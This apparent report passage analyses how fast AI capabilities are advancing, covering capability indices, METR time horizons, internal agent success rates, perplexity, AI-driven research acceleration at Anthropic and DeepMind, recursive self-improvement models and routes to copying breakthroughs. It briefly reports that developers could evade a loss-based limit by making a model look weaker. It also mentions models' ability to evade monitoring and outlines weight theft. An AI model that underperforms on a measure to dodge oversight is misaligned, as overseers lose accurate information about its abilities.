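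Single scores are too imprecise to reveal a change of pace. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That interval spans about half a year of progress. The change is clearer over longer periods. The best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, but by 40% and starting in October 2024.

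Companies also keep private versions of the index. OpenAI's has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the explainer *Epoch AI*.

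Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that AI capability has no good scale. A degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature, but nobody knows whether the step from 140 to 150 on a capability index is as large as the step from 150 to 160. Benchmarks may show which of two models is better without showing by how much, so the same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the axis. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon before comparing it with Epoch's own index.

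Lewis's objection is strongest against claims of gradual acceleration, because changing the scale of the axis can turn a straight line into a curve. A sudden change of pace is harder to dismiss this way, because no smooth change of scale can put a corner in a straight line. The 2024 speed-up is therefore better evidence of acceleration than a slight upward curve would be, even though the two measures give different dates and sizes for it.

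### Success rates inside AI companies

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin lists differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR acknowledges, including that the tasks never involve working with other agents and seldom penalise mistakes. Witkin also criticises the small, unrepresentative group of people whose completion times serve as the human baseline, and concludes that METR's graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

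In November 2026 OpenAI published data from its own staff that allow a comparison. Its *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The horizons in the table below are rough estimates, made by fitting a curve of the kind METR uses to the two groups' success rates for each month. The calculation treats tasks as taking a person 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other.

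| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon barely changed, because success rates rose most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are much less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data.

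Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories for August to October, ranging from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

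Researchers produced these data while doing their own work, so they did not hold the tasks constant. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. The trend overstates progress if researchers learned which tasks suit the agents, and understates it if they handed over harder work as the agents improved. The Rundown AI noted that the success charts in OpenAI's earlier report, from September, left out uncertain outcomes, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

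The writer Ramez Naam uses such data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the best-known charts are badly misleading. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from scores on the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted. Anthropic has released less such data, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

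In partial response, METR says its chart was never meant to show how much of a professional's job AI can do. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who already knows the project would be much faster. According to Naam, forecasters expected this to explain a gap of up to tenfold. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels.

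Naam is right that a 40-hour time horizon should not be read as a week of a researcher's work. On OpenAI's own tasks, the October data imply a horizon about 18 times shorter than that at a 50% success rate. The argument that progress is also far slower than the charts suggest is weaker, because it depends on using an 80% success rate. At 50%, OpenAI's agents still improved quickly, though somewhat more slowly than METR's trend.

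A threshold of 80% is also sensitive to failures that have little to do with a task's length. If one request in six fails because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool breaks, an agent has to succeed on 96% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for such problems, but nobody outside the company can check how common they are. The 80% figure is still more useful for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, since unreliable work needs checking.

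How soon AI will do long tasks in practice depends on the rate of growth as well as the size of the gap in level. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months if the horizon inside companies doubled every 3.6 months, and 25 months if it doubled every five months. If the 80% horizon continued to grow as slowly as the OpenAI data imply, it would take roughly eight to ten years.

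### Perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a measure based on perplexity rather than tasks. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A loss of 0.99, for example, gives a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

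OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for measuring AI progress by perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss. On the company's internal codebase, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, models developed transformative skills in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results. Researchers have tracked perplexity since the time of GPT-2, whereas benchmarks from that time are now useless. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.7, without knowing what they will be, and wants developers to base shared limits partly on this measure.

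Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in perplexity as a measure of progress. Laboratories use different data, so their figures are hard to compare, and perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where that floor is. As models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will represent larger gains in intelligence. Perplexity also does not measure improvements made after pretraining, including the ability to reason at length.

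Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's task-length estimates rose from four minutes to about six hours. Anyone who judged the pace by perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison between older and newer models.

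Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses of 0.902 to 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Ranking by loss would therefore put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, even though o3 is more capable.

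The difference comes from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could make models more likely to behave in unintended ways. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that developers could also evade the limit by training a model so that its loss looks worse without making it weaker.

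This second problem arises mainly once there is a limit to evade. For measuring pace, the more important flaw is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, as Pachocki and Kaplan agree. Kaplan would track loss alongside the capability of fully trained models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

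## Whether the speed will hold, rise or fall

The trends in the last section describe past progress, but planning requires an assumption about whether the pace of AI progress will hold, rise or fall. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a steady pace of 14 points a year adds 42 points in three years. If the pace doubles now and stays there, the gain is 84 points. If it drops to 3 points a year after one more normal year, the gain is 20 points.

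| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Steady trend | Compute, money and research effort keep growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of new advances |
| Acceleration | AI speeds up AI research by more than new advances get harder, and no other input holds it back |
| Plateau | An essential input runs short, or recent gains came from steps that developers cannot repeat |

A forecast of steady progress usually assumes that compute and effort will keep growing, because advances tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. METR gave this increasing difficulty as a reason why a marked acceleration at a leading company would be surprising.

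For the same reason, AI can speed up research a great deal without any visible acceleration. Suppose progress would have slowed by a third this year without AI, but AI makes research 1.5 times as fast. The two effects cancel, so the pace stays the same. Knowing whether the pace has risen therefore doesn't tell us how much slower it would be without AI.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic's internal data, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and internal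 surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They did not ask to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so METR relied on Anthropic's own measurements.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence for this speedup is Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index.

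| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval makes the estimate look much more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes largely from different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the tasks, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

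METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly before late 2025. If so, part of the acceleration is Anthropic recovering from a slow period, and 1.4 is a better guide to the frontier as a whole.

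The unreleased models make it less plausible that progress made a one-time jump. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding the latest internal models makes that argument hard to maintain and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Three of these internal models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An outside observer tracking releases would have missed this part of the trend.

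### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would still be about 1.2 times the old one.

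The 80% figure is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. For now, AI mostly assists human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff saw early signs of such contributions.

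In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR rightly treats these polls as very loose evidence. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers thought AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

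Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold productivity gain from AI as very unlikely. Taken literally, a gain of that size would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models speed developers up, unlike those of early 2025. Some developers refused to join the follow-up trial or kept some of their work out of it, so the real effect was probably larger than METR measured.

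### What outsiders can check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed key evidence from the public version, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

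The redactions matter most for predicting future progress. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current view. The assumption that the acceleration will continue depends on this finding, and nobody outside the two organisations can examine the evidence for it.

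There are also reasons to take METR's judgment seriously. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its members changed their minds after seeing the data. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

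Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. According to Brinsa, the company said in an August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under a 2x speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a 1.97x speedup.

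### Google DeepMind's finding of no significant speed-up

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" means the whole process of developing a better model, rather than single steps such as writing code.

The contrast with Anthropic is smaller than it first appears. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), Google DeepMind's internal index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 after. This 30% increase equals the low end of the range that METR considers plausible for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, but about six months of data may be too little to detect an acceleration of this size, so the result is compatible with either no acceleration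 or a moderate one.

The two studies also use different tests and starting dates, and each compares a company only with its own past. Suppose one company's yearly gain rises from 8 points to 15, and another's rises from 14 to 18 on the same scale. The first has sped up more, but the second is still improving faster.

Some of the difference may still be real. DeepMind also surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists, and found that people remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. The share of changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach half in early 2028.

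Google's leaders have given a different impression. In the same week as the safety report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had contributed to the Gemini 4 models' jump in quality and faster release. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that Kavukcuoglu gave no details of how Google does this and that he also credited investments and bets made six or seven months earlier.

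These remarks are hard to reconcile with the safety report, which attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment rather than to AI's help with research. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing later progress, or counting any use of AI in research as self-improvement. The company has an interest in both accounts. An interview about new models helps to sell them, and a finding of acceleration in a safety report would raise the company's own risk assessment. The report is better evidence because it includes measurements.

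If people are still essential for choosing experiments, how long that lasts depends on how quickly models improve at it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Models and 24 human experts designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which suggests that they matched the best human attempts around mid-2026.

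Eight tasks cannot represent a research programme at a leading company, where one decision may commit months of work and a large share of the available chips. But the result weakens the assumption that AI research will depend on people to choose experiments for long enough to slow progress.

### How software progress could feed on itself

An intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop in which each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. If AI tools double the speed of research but then stop improving it further, the pace rises once and levels off, without an explosion. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, such a feedback loop would compress many years of progress into months.

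The purest version of the argument assumes a fixed stock of chips. Software here means the algorithms and training methods that determine how much capability developers get from those chips. Once AI systems do all the research, improving the software has the same effect as adding researchers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research each month.

Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how much harder each advance is than the last. Let r be the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software is then proportional to total effort raised to the power r, so doubling software requires multiplying total effort by 2^(1/r). Research also goes twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

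| Value of r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 41 months. This can't happen, because no software can get unlimited capability from a fixed number of chips. The practical question is how many doublings are possible before r falls below 1. If r starts below 1, AI still adds research effort, but progress slows unless developers add more chips.

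Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that r is more likely than not to be above 1. They relied on past gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms, which researchers made while their supply of compute was also growing quickly. If much of those gains came from the extra compute, more research effort alone would achieve less than the past record suggests.

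METR's findings fit the early part of such a loop but do not show that one exists. AI has probably raised the pace of progress at Anthropic, and the better models that result may raise it again. But people still direct the work, so doubling the quality of the software does not yet double the research effort. To show that the loop is closing, METR would need to see the pace rise repeatedly as each new generation of models took over more of the work, and one year of data is too little for that.

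### Whether compute limits the feedback

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. If a thousand AI researchers share enough chips to run ten experiments at a time, most have to wait. Smaller experiments need fewer chips, but some methods that work in a small model fail in a large one, so developers have to test at close to full size.

A simple calculation shows why the limit matters. Suppose 60% of the time it takes to develop a model goes on work that AI can speed up, such as writing code and analysing results, and the other 40% on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the first part 12 times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

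1 / (0.4 + 0.6/12) ≈ 2.2

So staff could be right that they work 12 times as fast, even if the company's progress only doubles. If AI did the first part instantly, overall progress would still be at most 2.5 times as fast.

AI may also be able to shrink the 40% of time spent waiting, which would weaken this objection. If models choose experiments so well that each finding takes half as much compute, waiting time falls to 20% of the original total and the overall gain rises to 4 times. The TasteVal results are evidence for this kind of improvement. AI can also make training code run faster. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve agent sped up one key component of Gemini by 23%, according to Xataka.

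Economists describe the disagreement in terms of substitution, or how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* with data from four leading AI companies. In one version of their model, labour could easily replace compute. In another, which accounted for frontier experiments getting larger as models grow, it could hardly replace compute at all. The data do not settle the question, and they come from a period when companies could not suddenly add thousands of capable researchers.

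Limited compute could therefore prevent an explosion but still allow a substantial acceleration. If overall progress were 2.5 times as fast for two years, it would equal five years of progress at the old pace, which would be fast enough to matter for many policies.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Progress could plateau if developers run short of something they need. Data is the most familiar example. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if trends at the time continued. Developers now also train models on problems with answers a computer can check, and they can generate these problems in large numbers. This works well in mathematics and programming but less well for judgment and long projects, so a shortage of data might make progress uneven across tasks before it caused a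 general plateau.

Energy and investment limit the growth of compute. A developer can buy chips faster than a utility can build power stations and transmission lines, and it has to fund each increase in compute from revenue or investors' money. Alphabet planned to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026, and Xataka reports that investors' fears about the plan cut the company's market value by half a trillion dollars in a single day. If that spending doubled every year, it would pass $1.6 trillion in 2029, more than any company's annual revenue to date. Spending growth has to slow at some point unless AI produces extraordinary revenue.

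Progress might not slow as soon as compute growth does, because developers could still use the chips they already own for training and research. Under the fixed-chip argument above, software progress could even accelerate after hardware stops growing. But if r is below 1 and compute has driven much of past progress, the pace would fall within a few years.

Other arguments for a slowdown rest on the claim that recent gains were one-off. Reinforcement learning, which gave models their ability to reason at length, at first used a tiny share of training compute. A developer that raises this share from 1% to 50% gets 50 times as much reinforcement learning compute without buying more chips, but cannot do this again. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as total compute. If much of the improvement since 2024 came from this shift, progress should slow once companies have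 completed it.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (early 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, raised a similar doubt about the first signs of acceleration. He noted that Mythos was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. METR later found that compute growth did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which counts against this explanation but does not rule out every other one-off cause. For example, a burst of hiring or a better training method could raise the pace for a year and then stop helping.

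These arguments apply to different periods. Data and reinforcement learning might already be slowing some kinds of progress, while energy and investment are more likely to do so towards the end of the decade. METR's finding of no major bottleneck covers only 12 months, so it is compatible with a slowdown in 2028 or 2029. Policymakers can reasonably put little weight on a plateau when planning for next year, but not when planning to build a semiconductor industry over ten years.

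### Whether the outside world limits the speed

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even rapid progress in the laboratory would change the world slowly. They distinguish developing AI methods from building applications with them and from getting those applications adopted across the economy. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. Hospitals, courts and power companies have further reasons to move slowly, because their mistakes can kill people and regulators require evidence of safety.

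The argument also applies to capability. Some knowledge comes only from real use, because nobody has written it down and no simulation reproduces it. Makers of self-driving cars had to collect experience on public roads and could expand only as fast as their safety record allowed. If most valuable skills also have to be learned through real use, AI will improve at them only as fast as people allow it to be used.

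Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher now at METR, debated Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Asterisk magazine, 2025). She replied that AI companies can use new systems for their own research well before the rest of the economy adopts them. Hospitals may take ten years to change how they work, but this does not slow a laboratory that uses AI to build better AI. She also thought that models might learn general skills where they can practise easily, as in games, mathematics and programming, and apply them to messier work.

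The evidence from 2026 supports Cotra's first reply. Anthropic's staff used unreleased models in their research, and the company's progress probably sped up before customers had access to those models. The second reply is more doubtful. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and its November tests suggest that skill at checkable work has carried over to work that needs judgment much less well than an optimist might have hoped.

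Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for productivity, public services and other benefits that depend on large institutions. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because attackers need nobody's permission to use a new model. A government could therefore expect AI to transform the economy slowly and still have to prepare for fast-growing risks from attackers.

### The record of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies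 reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, and they had reached 94% by September.

Cotra's predictions show how quickly an expert's forecasts can become outdated. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised the prediction to more than 100 hours. By November the best model could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. The first forecast was too low, and the revised one now looks too high, although measurements at these lengths are imprecise.

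Many experts came to expect AGI later than they had a year before, then reversed themselves within months, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Anyone who followed expert opinion would have pushed back their own forecast shortly before evidence of acceleration began to accumulate.

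Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would help with AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate for the total acceleration at Anthropic is a factor of about 2. Even if AI accounts for only 80% of that increase, its contribution is well above Greenblatt's range.

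These errors are a good reason to distrust a plan that works only if progress in the next year or two is slower than the current trend, and to give little weight to a superforecaster consensus that has not been revised since 2025. But they are weaker evidence than the number of mistaken forecasters suggests, because most of them missed the same surge in mathematics, programming and revenue, which does not show that they would miss later changes.

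The record also does not justify adding a fixed correction to every forecast. Benchmark scores and revenue are much easier to predict than when AI will be able to run a research programme alone, and the forecasts Todd scored do not test anyone's ability to predict a plateau. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in autumn 2026 that full recursive self-improvement would begin in 3 to 12 months, according to iXBT. Since company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, a government should prepare for the specialists to be right, but would be rash to cancel plans that are useful only if they are wrong.

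## What it takes to reproduce a breakthrough

Sullivan and Feldman ask whether rivals can easily catch up after a breakthrough. That depends on what the rivals want to copy. They may want only the result, such as a proof or a list of software flaws that a model has found. They may want the method, meaning a usable description of how to train such a model. They may also want the trained model itself, or the capacity to keep producing advances, which takes chips, data, experienced staff and enough money to survive failed experiments.

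An actor can have the result of a breakthrough without the method, the method without the model, or the model without the capacity to build better ones. Anyone can use a published proof without knowing how to train the model that found it. OpenAI published a description of GPT-3's design, but not the model itself. According to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*, the investor Jenny Xiao said in 2024 that the models Chinese companies built from scratch were "not very good", so many used fine-tuned (lightly retrained) versions of Western ones. Those companies had capable models but little capacity to produce better ones.

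A follower can also download an open-weight model instead of reproducing it. Doing so doesn't provide the method used to make the model, because the weights do not reveal the training data or the failed experiments.

### Six routes to a copy

The cheapest help in reproducing a breakthrough is knowing that it can be done. Other developers can learn from an announcement which direction is worth funding, even though it may not describe the method. Suppose an experiment costs $50 million and would be worth $200 million if it worked. A laboratory that gives it a 10% chance of success should not run it, because the expected return is only $20 million. If a competitor announces success and the laboratory raises its estimate to 50%, the expected return rises to $100 million. The laboratory still has to spend the $50 million and employ people who can do the work.

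After OpenAI disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946, Anthropic employees said that Claude Mythos could solve it too, often in a different way, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. The copies of Mythos worked in isolation, but the employees chose the problem knowing that another model had already solved it.

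Rumours about a breakthrough may be enough for another group to reproduce it. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI heard about his unpublished work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and then concentrated on an often-ignored part of the problem. OpenAI denies all the allegations about where its proof came from. Even on Buckmaster's account, OpenAI already had a team on the problem and a model strong enough to finish it, so the rumour would have been useless to almost anyone else.

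A lab that reproduces a published method can skip much of the search for what works, but it still has to pay for the training run, find data and work out whatever the paper omits. The Chinese start-up 01.AI was eight months old when its model topped a leaderboard of open systems in November 2023. The company had taken some of its technology from Meta's Llama, but its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, told The Straits Times that it had trained the model from scratch with its own data and algorithms.

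Staff who change employers can fill in much of what papers omit, including which experiments failed and how to rescue a failing training run. Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million, which is still far less than the cost of a large data centre. The new employer still needs its own data centre, and recruits' knowledge goes out of date. Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent, thinks China needs three to five years to catch up.

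Distillation can transfer selected skills from one model to another with very little computing power. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained one of Alibaba's open models on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours, and the new model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. This worked because Alibaba had already pretrained a capable base model. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV in November 2026.

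Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over six hours. Running a single copy would take at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and serving millions of users would take far more. Breaking into a well-defended company takes considerable skill, but downloading leaked weights takes less. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. People who steal or download weights don't get the next model, so their copy soon falls behind unless they can improve it.

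Independent discovery uses nothing from the leader. It is the most expensive route because the follower pays for its dead ends as well as the successful run, but the follower comes to understand the method and builds at least some of the capacity to go further. Export controls and better security may delay independent discovery by limiting the follower's access to chips or information.

Followers usually combine several of these routes, so it is often hard to say which one mattered most.

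### GPT-3 and its early imitators

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The paper described the model's design, its size (175 billion parameters), and the mixture of text used to train it. OpenAI did not release the weights and instead sold access to the model.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, presents case studies of nine models similar to GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3, but nobody openly released an equally good one until Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. A government worried about a rich competitor should use the seven-month figure, and one worried about misuse by small groups should use the 23-month figure.

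An outsider at the time would have got the first figure wrong, because DeepMind did not publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021, a year after training the model. It apparently waited in part because it wanted to understand the possible harms before others could build something similar. A lab can therefore replicate a breakthrough long before outsiders know about it.

Before OPT-175B, organisations mostly reached this level by making small changes to existing methods, and none of them released their models. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) identifies access to enough compute as the primary obstacle, which is plausible given the scale of the computation. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Meta reported speeds of up to 147 trillion operations a second on each of the 992 chips it used for OPT-175B. At that speed, those chips would take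 about 25 days to complete a run of GPT-3's size.

Meta's training run to reproduce GPT-3 took about two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and engineers had to replace more than 100 machines. Nobody could have learned how to handle these failures from the GPT-3 paper. Meta published its engineers' logbook with the model, which made this practical knowledge available to later imitators.

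In *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, Cottier (2022) reports that the cost of replicating GPT-3 fell significantly in two years as chips became better value and researchers published more information and software. Even so, every organisation that built a comparable model was either a well-funded company or part of a collaboration that included one or had government backing, so the lower cost may still have been far beyond most universities.

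The GPT-3 case is a poor guide to how long replication takes today. In 2020 few organisations believed that training on much more text would be worthwhile, so scepticism caused some of the delay. By 2026 every serious developer was following frontier models closely and had the staff to respond. The difference between building a model and obtaining one still matters, because training a frontier model requires chips that few can buy.

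### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train them to work through problems. It also reported that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the models' full reasoning from users. Other developers learned that the approach worked and roughly what to try.

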